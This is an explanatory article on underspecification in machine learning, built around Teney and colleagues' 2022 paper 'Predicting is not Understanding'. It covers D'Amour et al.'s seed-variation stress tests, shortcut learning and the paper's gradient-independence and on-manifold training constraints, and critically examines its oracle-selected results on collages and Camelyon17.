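# Damien Teney's "Predicting is not Understanding": underspecification in machine learning

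## Equal test scores, different behaviour: the problem as it stood in 2020

Underspecification in machine learning occurs when many models fit the training data and score equally well on similar held-out data, yet differ in other properties that matter. *Predicting is not Understanding*, which Damien Teney, Maxime Peyrard and Ehsan Abbasnejad presented at the computer vision conference ECCV in 2022, proposed a way to detect underspecification and partly address it. Teney worked at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland and at the Australian Institute for Machine Learning, where Abbasnejad also worked. Peyrard was at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. The paper took the term "underspecification" from a large empirical study that a team led by two Google researchers had posted in November 2020.

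### How standard training settles on a model

Suppose someone wants a program that tells photographs of birds from photographs of cars. The usual procedure starts with a pile of labelled photographs, which the practitioner splits at random into a training set and a validation set. The practitioner also picks an architecture, typically a neural network with a fixed layout and a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Each setting of the parameters gives a different function from images to labels. Training searches for the setting with the lowest average error on the training set:

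θ* = the θ that minimizes (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f_θ(xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is one of the n training images, yᵢ is its label, f_θ is the function that the parameters θ produce, and L measures how wrong a prediction is. This is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). The search does not use the validation photographs, so a network that had merely memorized its training examples would do badly on them. The practitioner uses the validation score to check for this and to choose between architectures and settings.

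A random split draws the training and validation sets from the same distribution, so the validation score estimates accuracy only on more photographs of the same kind, called in-distribution (ID) data. A model in use often receives out-of-distribution (OOD) data instead, such as pictures from another city or scans from a hospital that supplied none of the training examples. Teney and colleagues use "OOD" only for covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for any given input stays the same.

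Teney and colleagues use the example of recognizing birds. In most collections of photographs, birds appear in nature and cars appear in cities. One function could rely on the bird's shape and another on the greenery behind it, and both would label nearly every training and validation picture correctly. They would give different labels to a picture of a bird in a street. The background is then a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The photographs alone don't show that it is spurious, and shape is not the best feature to prefer for every task. Teney and colleagues point out that colour or texture may deserve priority over shape in recognizing traffic signs or in outlining regions of a medical image. Choosing between the functions requires knowledge about the task, which more photographs of the same kind would not supply.

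When a function that relies on shape and one that relies on background have the same training error, which one is learned depends on the method's inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one function over others that fit the data equally well. Every method needs such a bias, even on in-distribution data, because a finite set of examples never determines the answer for a new example.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, showed the effect in a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. At least three features could separate the two classes: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and location. The network learned to use location, and its accuracy fell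 to random guessing when the objects moved. The network was fully connected, with a separate connection for every pixel. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have relied on location, so it would have learned a different rule from the same data.

Geirhos and colleagues use the term "shortcut" for such a rule, which does well on ID tests but fails on OOD ones. Their examples include a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, partly from a metal token visible in the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

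### Why networks tend to pick the same shortcut

Standard training systematically favours some of the available rules over others. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied its tendency to find simple models and defined "simple" precisely. On their synthetic data, a feature's simplicity depends on how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows, with a single straight cut being the simplest.

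Shah and colleagues also built an image version. Each picture had a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph of a vehicle in the other. A zero always appeared with an automobile and a one with a truck, so a network could learn the task from either half. After training, they scrambled one half at a time so that it no longer carried any information about the label. The network's ability to separate the two classes fell to chance when the digits were scrambled but stayed perfect when the vehicles were. The networks had learned only the digit. On synthetic data, they relied on the simplest feature even where it predicted the label less accurately than the complex ones did, and combining several networks into an ensemble did not remove this reliance. Shah and colleagues showed the effect on datasets of their own design and conjectured that it holds more widely.

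Simplicity bias is a form of inductive bias, and *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes it as a preference that networks have even before training. This preference is often useful. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for activation functions (the simple nonlinear steps inside a network) that would suit particular tasks better than the standard ones. For image classification, they found functions nearly the same as the standard ones, which suggests that the usual bias is close to optimal for that task. They found better functions for several other problems, including cases of shortcut learning.

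### What makes a pipeline underspecified

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), by Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and 38 co-authors, made the problem prominent. In the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* version, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) define a pipeline as the full procedure for training and validating a predictor, and call it underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors with equally strong test performance. Because the definition applies to the procedure, one cannot detect the problem from a single trained model's test score. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, a summary for general readers, D'Amour and Heller (2021) describe underspecification as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those their pipeline enforces.

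D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from an older and better-known cause of failure, a structural conflict between training and deployment. Suppose many of the training photographs of birds are so blurred that shape gives the right label 90% of the time and background 97%. The model with the lowest error must then use the background, and ERM will favour it in every run. A practitioner who insists on shape has to change the data or the objective, and will lose some ID accuracy. Now suppose the photographs are sharp and both features work equally well. The network can then represent a model that relies on shape and has a top validation score, but nothing in the pipeline favours it over one that relies on background. The practitioner can add the missing requirement without losing any ID accuracy, which makes underspecification the more hopeful diagnosis.

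### An epidemic with two futures

D'Amour and colleagues explain the idea with a standard model of epidemics, in which people pass from susceptible to infected to recovered. Two numbers govern it. One is β, the number of people an infected person infects per day while everyone else is still susceptible. The other is D, the average length of an infection in days. If s and i are the susceptible and infected shares of the population, then

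ds/dt = −β s i

di/dt = β s i − i/D

At the start, almost everyone is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and the second equation becomes di/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) i. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not the individual values of β and D.

The two outbreaks below are illustrations with invented values, not results from the study. Infections peak when new cases equal recoveries, which is when s has fallen to 1/R, where R = βD. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating from s ≈ 1 gives i = 1 − s + (ln s)/R, so infections peak at 1 − (1 + ln R)/R.

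| β (per day) | D (days) | Early growth, β − 1/D (per day) | R = βD | Infected share at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | 3 | about 30% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0.2 | 2 | about 15% |

In both outbreaks, infections initially double about every three and a half days. A forecaster who holds back some of the early days to validate the model cannot tell which pair is right, because both predict those days equally well. Yet one pair implies twice as many people ill at once as the other. Which pair the fitting procedure returns can depend on arbitrary choices such as the starting values of its search. The true pair fits the early data as well as any other, so there is no structural conflict. Outside information, such as a clinical estimate of how long patients stay infectious, would show which pair is right.

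### Retraining with a new seed

No one can derive the set of equally good solutions for a large neural network with simple algebra, so D'Amour and colleagues looked for it by experiment. They ran nearly identical pipelines many times, with changes too small to affect the validation score in practice. Mostly they changed the random seed, which determines the network's initial parameters and the order of the training examples. Then they put the models through stress tests, which measure properties that ordinary validation leaves out, such as accuracy on corrupted images or on a particular group of patients. If the models score about the same on the validation set but differ on a stress test, the pipeline does not determine the property that the test measures.

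In the image experiment, D'Amour and Heller trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The copies reached 75.9% accuracy, plus or minus 0.11 percentage points. The researchers also fine-tuned BiT, a larger model already trained on 300 million images, 30 times, and these versions reached 86.2%, plus or minus 0.09. By the usual standard of test accuracy, the models in each set were interchangeable. The researchers then stress-tested them on ImageNet-C, which applies pixelation, motion blur and changes of contrast or brightness to the standard test pictures. On some of these tests, they report, accuracy varied between the ResNet-50 copies by orders of magnitude more than it did on the clean pictures. BiT showed a similar pattern despite having trained on far more images. Keeping only the most robust copy would not have solved the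 problem, because a model's performance on one kind of corruption was a poor guide to its performance on another.

The performance of models that detect eye disease from retinal photographs varied more with the seed on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than one would expect from their ordinary test scores. Models for skin conditions had stable overall accuracy across seeds, but their accuracy varied within groups of patients with different skin types. In language models, the seed changed how much predictions relied on correlations between gender and occupation.

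The genetic example uses a polygenic risk score, not a neural network. The score predicts a medical outcome by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so several can serve almost equally well as the marker for one stretch of the genome. Which variants are inherited together differs between populations. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors using different choices of marker, then compared how the predictors ranked in the training population and in a second population. The rank correlation was 0.135, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Picking the best predictor in the first population was therefore nearly useless for finding a good one for the second.

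The differences in ID scores between seeds are largely noise. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks to convergence on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and split the test set in half. The quarter of the networks with the best scores on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02%. Their higher scores came from luck with those particular test images, not from being better models. But Jordan also found that the differences between runs are real when the test data come from a different distribution than the training data. This strengthens the 2020 result, because the models are even more alike on ID data than their scores suggest and still differ OOD.

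The pattern persists in models built after 2020. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech recognition system built on a language model with six different seeds. All six runs began from identical weights, so the seed affected only such things as the order of the training data. Word error rates varied by 0.04 percentage points across runs on held-out recordings from the training corpus, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a separate collection. The run with the lowest error on the training corpus had the highest on Common Voice. A larger and more varied training set reduced, but did not eliminate, the seed's effect on differences between groups of speakers. The study covers only six runs of one model in English, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but the gap between 0.04 and 8.57 is large enough that the pattern would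 hold even if these estimates were well off.

### What new seeds could not reveal

Changing the random seed explores only part of the set of good models. Wide variation on a stress test proves that the pipeline does not fully determine a model's behaviour, but narrow variation is weak evidence that it does. Simplicity bias is probably one reason. Shah and colleagues trained networks on images that combined digits and vehicles, either of which was enough to predict the label. The networks used the digit across all the architectures and optimizers they tried. Fifty new seeds would very likely have produced fifty networks that also used the digit and agreed closely with one another, and an observer might have concluded that the data determined the solution.

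The experiments also do not produce a model that relies on the features a user wants. Someone can retrain a bird classifier many times and never get one that relies on shape. D'Amour and Heller recommended that practitioners first write down their requirements as stress tests and then try to meet them with known techniques, such as data augmentation (training on altered copies of the examples), pretraining and causal knowledge. They expected this to take several rounds and considerable expertise in the field. Teney and colleagues called the 2020 work an observational study and set out to complement it by training several models at once under a penalty that makes them rely on different features.

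## How the method trains models that rely on different features, 2021 to 2022

The 2022 method extends one from the year before. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) trained a collection of classifiers at once on the same images. All had the same architecture, and an extra term in the training loss grew whenever two of them responded to the input in the same way. The researchers left the decision about which classifier was right until after training, when someone could use knowledge that the training images lacked.

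### Comparing models by their input gradients

To penalize similarity between models, Teney and colleagues compared the models' input gradients rather than their parameters, because two networks with different parameters can compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves every output unchanged. A model's input gradient is a vector that measures how its output changes with a small change in each element of its input. If a bird classifier relies on the greenery behind the bird, brightening a leaf changes its output but brightening a wing does not, so the gradient's large entries are at background pixels.

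For two classifiers g₁ and g₂ and a training input x, the 2021 penalty is the dot product of their gradients, which multiplies the two vectors element by element and adds up the results:

δ(x) = ∇g₁(x) · ∇g₂(x)

The full objective is the sum of the classifiers' ordinary losses plus λ times the sum of δ over all pairs of classifiers and all training inputs. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. On the more realistic datasets, x was a list of features from a shared pretrained network rather than the raw image. The classifiers were small enough to train on a laptop.

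A first-order approximation links the gradients to OOD behaviour. For a new input x′ near x,

g(x′) ≈ g(x) + (x′ − x) · ∇g(x)

The ordinary loss pushes every classifier towards the same value of g(x), the one that gives the right label. If the classifiers' gradients differ, the second term of the approximation differs too, and their predictions diverge as x′ moves away from the training data. The approximation is good only for nearby inputs, so it makes different behaviour on distant OOD data plausible but does not guarantee it.

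Because of simplicity bias, Teney and colleagues had reason to expect the extra classifiers to be useful. If ordinary training returns the simplest predictor that fits the data, a varied collection must include more complex ones. Whether those are better depends on the task.

Teney and his colleagues began by training the models one after another, each with a penalty for resembling the earlier ones. On images that contained a handwritten digit, every new model used another pixel of the digit, and none relied on a different part of the picture. They had built a version that trained the models in parallel only as a baseline, and were surprised when it worked better.

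### Why the 2021 method needed dozens of models

Parallel training reduced this problem but didn't remove it. The main test images were collages of four tiles. Any one tile was enough to predict the label, and the tile showing a digit was the easiest to learn. The researchers used collages of 16 × 16 = 256 pixels. If one model responds only to a pixel at the top of the digit and another responds only to a pixel at the bottom, the dot product of their gradients is zero, yet both models rely on the digit. A large group of models can avoid the penalty this way without learning anything about the other three tiles.

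Teney and colleagues tried collections of 8 to 96 models on the collages and reported that using more than 64 models seemed to help. Even in large collections, more of the models relied on the simpler tiles than on the others. The researchers had no rule for choosing the number of models. One model might mix robust and spurious features if the collection was too small, and each might hold only part of a robust solution if it was too large. In reply to a reviewer, they cited a theoretical result that the models in a very large collection no longer break down into simpler independent functions. They conceded that these functions are not guaranteed to correspond to features a person would recognize.

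### The degree of underspecification

The 2022 paper aimed to define underspecification formally and to make the method work with fewer models. Teney and colleagues start from what they call the underspecification gap, the difference between the information a dataset provides and the information needed to perform as desired on the task. What is desired varies, since one user may want fairness and another a model that people can interpret. The paper considers only OOD performance.

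Their Definition 1 tries to turn the gap into a number. Let H be the set of all models that a given architecture can represent. Take the largest subset H′ that meets these conditions:

- every model in H′ has an average error below a small threshold on the training data;
- every model in H′ also has an average error below a small threshold on the validation data;
- for any two different models in H′, the probability that they assign different labels to an OOD input is approximately 1.

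The degree of underspecification is then vol(H′)/vol(H), the share of the model space that H′ occupies. The definition counts only behaviour on inputs that could occur naturally. Teney and colleagues note that virtually every model would be severely underspecified without that restriction, since training data don't determine how a network should label random static.

Taken literally, the condition on OOD predictions is almost impossible to meet. This is an original observation, not an argument from the paper. The definition concerns binary classifiers, so at least two of any three must agree on any given input. At most two of the three pairs can therefore disagree on that input, and the average disagreement between pairs cannot exceed 2/3. The limit falls as the collection grows. With 24 classifiers, disagreement peaks at a 12–12 split, where 144 of the 276 pairs disagree, or 52%. All pairs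 can disagree almost everywhere only if there are no more than two models, but the method trains between 4 and 24 with good results.

The volume ratio has a related defect. It is zero for every dataset, because two models are two points in parameter space and points have no volume. Lowering the required disagreement from nearly 1 to, say, 1/3 would allow more models but would not fix this. A tiny change in a network's parameters hardly changes its predictions, so models that must all disagree on a third of inputs cannot be close together, and H′ is still a set of isolated points. Counting these models would make more sense than measuring their volume. A lower threshold would also suit the collages, where any two models disagree on half of the images if the tiles vary independently and each model classifies a different tile perfectly.

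The flaw does not affect the training procedure, which never uses the ratio. Teney and colleagues do not compute the ratio for any dataset. They present their training constraints as following from the definition, but in practice they require only statistical independence, which is weaker than near-total disagreement.

### From independence to orthogonal gradients

That requirement comes from *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (2019), in which Ross, Pan and colleagues sought ensemble members that extrapolate differently away from the training data. They called two models locally independent at an input if a small step that increases one model's output as fast as possible leaves the other's output unchanged. Teney and colleagues found this work only after writing their 2021 paper, and in 2022 they adopted the statistical version of its definition. In this version, two models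 are locally independent at an input x if their outputs are statistically independent when a little Gaussian noise, with the same spread σ in every direction, is added to x. A collection of models is globally independent on a dataset if every pair is locally independent at every example.

No one can check this directly for every pair at every training step, but very small noise makes the problem simple. Write the noise as ε. Each model's output then changes by approximately ∇f(x) · ε, a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, which is itself Gaussian. For two models f₁ and f₂,

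covariance of the changes = σ² ∇f₁ · ∇f₂

variances of the changes = σ² ‖∇f₁‖² and σ² ‖∇f₂‖²

Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the correlation. The σ² cancels and leaves the cosine of the angle between the gradients. For two jointly Gaussian variables, the correlation determines the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reveals about the other:

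MI = −½ ln(1 − cos²(∇f₁, ∇f₂))

This is zero exactly when the cosine is zero, so in the limit of small noise, independent outputs and orthogonal gradients amount to the same thing. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) contains a step-by-step proof. The independence constraint is the training penalty built on this result. For each pair of models it equals the squared cosine, which Ross and colleagues had already used as a penalty to train their ensembles:

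L_indep = cos²(∇f₁, ∇f₂) = (∇f₁ · ∇f₂)² / (‖∇f₁‖² ‖∇f₂‖²)

Suppose an input has two elements and the models' gradients are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The first model responds only to the first element, while the second responds to both. Each gradient has length 1 and their dot product is 0.6, so the penalty, which is the squared cosine, is 0.36. The mutual information is −½ ln 0.64, or about 0.22 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The penalty and the mutual information both fall to zero if training turns the second gradient to (0, 1). If training turns it to (1, 0) instead, the penalty reaches its maximum of 1 and the mutual information becomes infinite.

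The squared cosine depends only on the directions of the gradients. Doubling the second gradient to (1.2, 1.6) leaves the squared cosine at 0.36 but raises the dot product used in 2021 from 0.6 to 1.2, so a network could reduce the 2021 penalty by shortening its gradients. The dot product can also be negative, so minimizing it favors gradients that point in opposite directions.

The theory supports using the cosine, but the experimental results were less clear. In 2021 Teney and colleagues tried cosine distances and found them no better than dot products. In 2022 they went back to the dot product for collages processed by a pretrained network, writing that it "works better but we don't know why."

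### Keeping the gradients on the data manifold

Orthogonality alone does not stop models from dividing the digit between them pixel by pixel. Teney and colleagues attributed this to the noise in the definition, which spreads equally in all directions. Most directions in pixel space lead to images that no camera would produce. Natural photographs occupy a small, lower-dimensional part of the space, called the data manifold, and only changes along it matter for natural inputs.

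Suppose an input has three elements, (x, y, z), and z is 0 in all natural data, so the manifold is the plane z = 0. One model has the gradient (1, 0, 1) and another has (1, 0, −1). Their dot product is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so they fully satisfy the independence constraint. But z never changes on the plane, so both outputs change with x in the same way. If the models agree at one point on the plane and have these gradients everywhere, they give the same prediction for every natural input.

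Ross and colleagues had already seen this problem. Their remedy was to project each gradient onto the manifold first and then compare the projections. Both gradients in the example project to (1, 0, 0), so the squared cosine becomes 1 and exposes the duplication. When Teney and colleagues tried this, the networks proved too hard to train. They later found that it worked for linear classifiers, but for networks they kept the ordinary independence constraint and added a second penalty, the on-manifold constraint:

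L_manifold = ‖proj(∇f) − ∇f‖²

Here proj(∇f) is the projection of the gradient onto the manifold at the given input. The penalty is the squared length of the part of the gradient that remains after subtracting this projection.

| Gradients of the two models | Independence penalty | Squared cosine after projection | On-manifold penalty for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
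| (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the second pair incurs neither penalty, and its models respond to different natural changes. A plane cannot contain a third direction at right angles to both gradients. In general, the number of exactly orthogonal gradients cannot exceed the number of dimensions, as Ross and colleagues pointed out for their method. Confining the gradients to the manifold lowers that limit from the number of pixels to the manifold's dimension, which Teney and colleagues estimated at about 24 for the collages. They also write that the number of models satisfying the independence constraint grows exponentially with the input dimension, which can be true only if the gradients are nearly rather than exactly orthogonal.

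The method learns the manifold of natural images from examples because nobody has a formula for it. The simpler option is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most. The method then projects a gradient by keeping only its components along the leading directions. This is fast but treats the manifold as flat. The other option, a variational autoencoder, can represent a curved manifold. It is a network that compresses each input to a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them.

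The penalty requires projecting a gradient onto the manifold, but an autoencoder reconstructs images. Teney and colleagues therefore pass the gradient through the autoencoder's layers with modified rules. A linear layer multiplies the gradient by the usual weights but omits the constant term. A layer that sets negative values to zero blocks the same positions as it does for the image, and the final S-shaped function becomes multiplication by its slope. These are the rules of calculus for how the reconstruction changes when the image moves slightly in the gradient's direction. A good autoencoder reproduces a move that stays on the manifold but removes much of one that leads off it.

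Both options require unlabelled data, ideally including the kind of OOD inputs that the model will receive in use. For the collages, the researchers used the training and test images together, without labels. The 2021 method needed only the training set until selection. The unlabelled data add information about which variations occur, but not about which of them should determine the label.

### The full procedure

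The number of models, M, comes first. Teney and colleagues set it to the manifold's estimated dimension, which they calculate from the distances between neighbouring examples. They then train all M models together. For each training example, the loss is

(1/M) Σₘ L_pred(fₘ) + (λ_indep/M²) Σₘ Σₖ L_indep(fₘ, fₖ) + (λ_manifold/M) Σₘ L_manifold(fₘ)

L_pred is the ordinary prediction loss, and the two λ values set the strength of the constraints. As written, the double sum also includes terms that compare each model with itself. These always equal 1, so they do not affect training.

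The penalties slow the models' progress on the task, so an optional second stage removes them. To stop the models from all drifting back to the easiest feature, the researchers mask the training images differently for each model. For every element of every image, they find the model whose gradient is largest there. Only that model receives the original value, while the others receive a random value taken from another image in the same batch. Each model then trains further on its own masked images, with the prediction loss alone. Retraining the models from scratch on the masked images gives very similar results.

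The last stage combines several models into one. It requires an external criterion for ranking the models, which in the experiments was accuracy on a labelled OOD validation set. The researchers take the two best models and merge their masks, keeping every element that either mask kept. They train a new model with the merged mask and add it to the collection. If the new model is now the best, they repeat the step, usually two or three times in all. They call this distillation, a term that usually means training on the outputs of older models, but here the new model learns from the original labels. The process also differs from ensembling, which averages predictions and so keeps the influence of every model, including those that rely on spurious features.

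Because the models share batches of data and an architecture, much of the computation can run in parallel, and training time grows more slowly than the number of models. If the models use a shared feature extractor, it has to stay fixed. Otherwise, the independence constraint might cause the extractor to copy one feature into several channels, and the models could then satisfy the constraint by using different copies.

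### Counting the models that converge

If the data allow only one good solution, a second model cannot fit them and stay independent of the first. The number of independent models that fit the data might therefore be a practical measure of underspecification. Ross and colleagues suggested something similar in 2019. Their synthetic datasets supported exactly two independent models, and they hypothesized that the best combination of ensemble size and penalty strength could characterize the ambiguity in a real dataset.

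Teney and colleagues vary in how strongly they link the number of trainable models to a task's underspecification. In the abstract on the proceedings website, they write that this number characterizes the degree of underspecification. The abstract printed with the paper lacks that sentence, and the main text uses the milder "indicates". They are most cautious in the supplement, where they report that the prediction loss stayed high for some models while others converged normally. They propose that counting the models that converge "could potentially serve" as a measure, and leave a thorough validation to future work.

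The caution is justified because the count depends on the strength of the penalties and on how low the loss must fall before a model counts as converged, and the paper fixes neither. The count also depends on how finely the models divide the input. The collages have four tiles, but the method gave good results with anything from 4 to 24 models, and the larger collections learned smaller pieces of the image. A count of 24 would therefore not mean 24 meaningfully different ways to understand the task. Finding even two accurate models that behave differently on OOD data is firmer evidence of underspecification, since it shows that the training and validation data did not determine how a model should behave on OOD data.

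## What the 2022 experiments found

Teney and colleagues used oracle selection for the headline accuracies in the 2022 paper. They trained a collection of models, scored each one on the test data and reported the best, as if a perfect selection method had chosen it. A high score therefore shows that the collection contains a good model, but not that anyone could have found it without the test labels. The best score can also rise when the average model gets no better. For example, if standard training always gives 68% accuracy and a penalty spreads the models evenly between 55% and 81%, the best score rises by 13 points while the average stays at 68%.

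Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argued that a method for generalizing to new kinds of data is incomplete until it specifies how to choose a model. They accept oracle results from incomplete methods as stepping stones, but not as a valid benchmark, provided that researchers label the results as such and limit access to the test data. In 2021 Teney and colleagues took the opposite view and treated training and selection as separate problems. They considered the best model's score an upper bound on what any selection method could achieve, including methods not yet invented.

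They also checked whether the oracle's choice was just luck. On PACS, a benchmark that shows the same kinds of object in four visual styles, they picked the model that did best on art paintings and tested it on detecting horses and people in a different collection, VLCS. It scored 79.7 on a scale where 50 is chance, against 74.6 for the best model from standard training. The gains on PACS itself were modest. The best model's accuracy, averaged over the four styles, rose from 82.9% to 84.2%, and a random model's rose from 82.0% to 82.9%. On BAR, which tests whether a model can recognize activities such as climbing in unfamiliar surroundings, the best of 64 models rose from 64.9% to 67.1%, and the average model, which shows what to expect from a random choice, rose from 62.0% to 64.4%.

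### Collages: four features, one of them easy

Each collage has four tiles, which show a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST, a 0 or 1 from the house numbers of SVHN, a pullover or coat from Fashion-MNIST, and an automobile or truck from CIFAR-10. In training, any one of the tiles predicts the label. Teney and colleagues used four test sets. In each, one tile still predicts the label and the other three are random, so a model's scores on the four sets show which tiles it uses. A model that ignores the informative tile scores about 50%.

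| Training method | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, 8 models | 99.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| 2021 penalty, 8 models | 99.5% | 53.5% | 53.3% | 50.5% | 64.2% |
| 2021 penalty, 128 models | 98.7% | 84.9% | 71.6% | 61.5% | 79.2% |
| Both 2022 constraints, 8 models | 96.5% | 85.1% | 61.1% | 62.1% | 76.2% |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 99.7% | 90.9% | 81.4% | 67.4% | 84.8% |
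| The same, after three rounds of combination | 99.9% | 92.3% | 80.8% | 68.5% | 85.4% |
| Upper bound: training on data like the test set | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% | 85.5% |

Models trained the standard way used only a few pixels of the handwritten digit. Dropout and penalties on gradient size barely helped, with averages of 64.1% or less.

The averages in the last column combine up to four different models, one chosen for each test set, and no single model could reach the higher ones. The paper does not make this point, but it follows from the design. Every tile varies at random in all four test sets, and only the rule for the label differs. A model that reads all four tiles perfectly does best by going with the majority. Of the 16 equally likely combinations, all four tiles agree in 2, three agree in 8, and the tiles split evenly in 6, so the model's average accuracy is (2 × 1 + 8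 × ¾ + 6 × ½)/16, or 68.75%. Because a collage contains no information about which tile will matter, the oracle stands in for a user who knows.

The two constraints worked only together. The on-manifold constraint alone gave the same accuracy as standard training. The independence constraint alone required far more than 32 models before any of them used a tile other than the handwritten digit. With both constraints, as few as four models covered all four tiles, and their input gradients highlighted whole regions of the image. The networks were fully connected and had no built-in information about which pixels were neighbours, so the regions must have come from the model of the data manifold.

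Without fine-tuning, the new method with 8 models averages 3 points less than the 2021 method with 128, mostly because it scores lower on the clothing tile. Fine-tuning adds more than 8 points, but the researchers list no fine-tuned version of the 2021 models, so part of the new method's final lead may come from fine-tuning. It is also unclear how many models were used for the combined result, because the table lists it under 8 models but the text suggests 24.

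For the 2022 experiments, Teney and colleagues regenerated the collages with smoother downsampling, which they chose because it suits the manifold assumption, and used a network with one hidden layer instead of two. In this setup, the 2021 penalty reached only 64.2% with 8 models. The 2021 paper had reported an average of 73.7% with 8 models and 78.5% with 96, compared with 62.7% for standard training. With 8 models, the new method therefore leads the old one by 12 points on the new images, but it beats the old method's 2021 result on the original images by only 2.5 points.

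Accuracy fell with more than about 24 models, which is close to the limit implied by the manifold's estimated dimension. This agreement supports the researchers' account of how the constraints work.

The method also modelled the manifold using unlabelled test images, which a real user might not have. The four tiles switch class together in the training images but separately in the test images, which strongly hints that they are separate features. The training images contain some of this information, since the particular digit and the particular coat vary independently within a class. The paper reports no run that used training images alone, so it is unknown how much the hint helped.

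The researchers repeated the experiment with features from a pretrained ResNet-18 instead of raw pixels. Standard training averaged 62.6%, and 24 models with both constraints averaged 87.1%. The upper bound was 95.1%, so these stronger features left more room for improvement.

### Camelyon17: new classifiers on frozen features

The collages contain four useful features by design. Camelyon17 is a harder test that uses real medical images. In the version from the benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020), a model must decide whether small patches cut from microscope slides of lymph nodes contain tumour tissue. The slides come from five hospitals, three for training, one for validation and one for testing. Differences in how hospitals stain the tissue are probably the main obstacle. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), models with 95% accuracy on ID data scored from about 50% to 95% on the test hospital.

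Teney and colleagues took networks that the WILDS team had already trained, froze them, and trained only new linear classifiers on the 1,024 features each network produces. A linear classifier's input gradient is its list of weights, so the penalties take little computation.

With the first network, standard training reached 68.4% accuracy on the test hospital. The independence constraint raised the best classifier's accuracy to 74.6%. Projecting the gradients onto the manifold before comparing them raised it to 81.6%, and fine-tuning and combining classifiers brought accuracy to 82.5%. These figures average six runs of 12 classifiers each, according to the table (the text gives 10). Changing the standard classifier's seed moved its accuracy by about 0.1 points. The independent classifiers' accuracies ranged widely above and below the standard classifier's, and their in-distribution accuracy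 did not predict which would do well at the test hospital.

The network stayed frozen, so the improvement cannot come from new features. The network already computed features that work at the new hospital, but the standard classifier used them poorly. This is the paper's most informative result because it shows that at least part of the failure is in the last layer.

The first network's gain of 14.1 points is the second largest among the ten networks in the appendix, though, which the WILDS team had trained with different seeds. The best classifier improved accuracy on all ten, by 0.9 to 15.1 points, with a mean of about 7. The final accuracy ranges from 63.7% to 84.3%, so the choice of network matters more than the method does.

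### Is the comparison with other methods fair?

The paper's table lists the 82.5% alongside five results from Sagawa, Koh and colleagues' *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021), four of which are lower. The two papers used different procedures. Sagawa and colleagues tuned their models on the validation hospital, without using the test hospital's labels, and averaged their results over separately trained networks. Teney and colleagues chose the classifier that performed best on the test hospital and used a single network for the headline figure. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had warned against comparing oracle results like this one with baselines tuned without an oracle.

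Averaging over the ten networks removes one of the differences. The mean for standard training is then 70.8%, which matches Sagawa and colleagues' figure for standard training without data augmentation. The mean for the new method is 77.6%.

| Method | Accuracy on the test hospital | Data used to choose the model |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 method, mean over ten networks | 77.6% | Test hospital |
| CORAL, which aligns feature statistics across hospitals | 77.9% | Validation hospital |
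| Standard training with data augmentation | 82.0% | Validation hospital |
| Noisy Student, which also trains on predicted labels | 86.7% | Validation hospital |
| SwAV, which pretrains on unlabelled images | 91.4% | Validation hospital |

The 2022 paper leaves out the results for SwAV and for standard training with augmentation. On these numbers, the new method does about as well as CORAL, even though an oracle chose its best classifier. But the new method is also at a disadvantage, because its rivals retrain whole networks and use augmentation, including colour changes that imitate differences in staining, while it only adds a linear layer to a network apparently trained without such augmentation. The table is therefore a poor basis for ranking the methods. The comparison with standard training on the same frozen features is sounder, because the oracle chose the best classifier for both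 methods.

Camelyon17 also has only one test hospital. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends several test domains, because oracle model selection can raise the score more when there is only one. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes access to the test environment during model selection as unrealistic.

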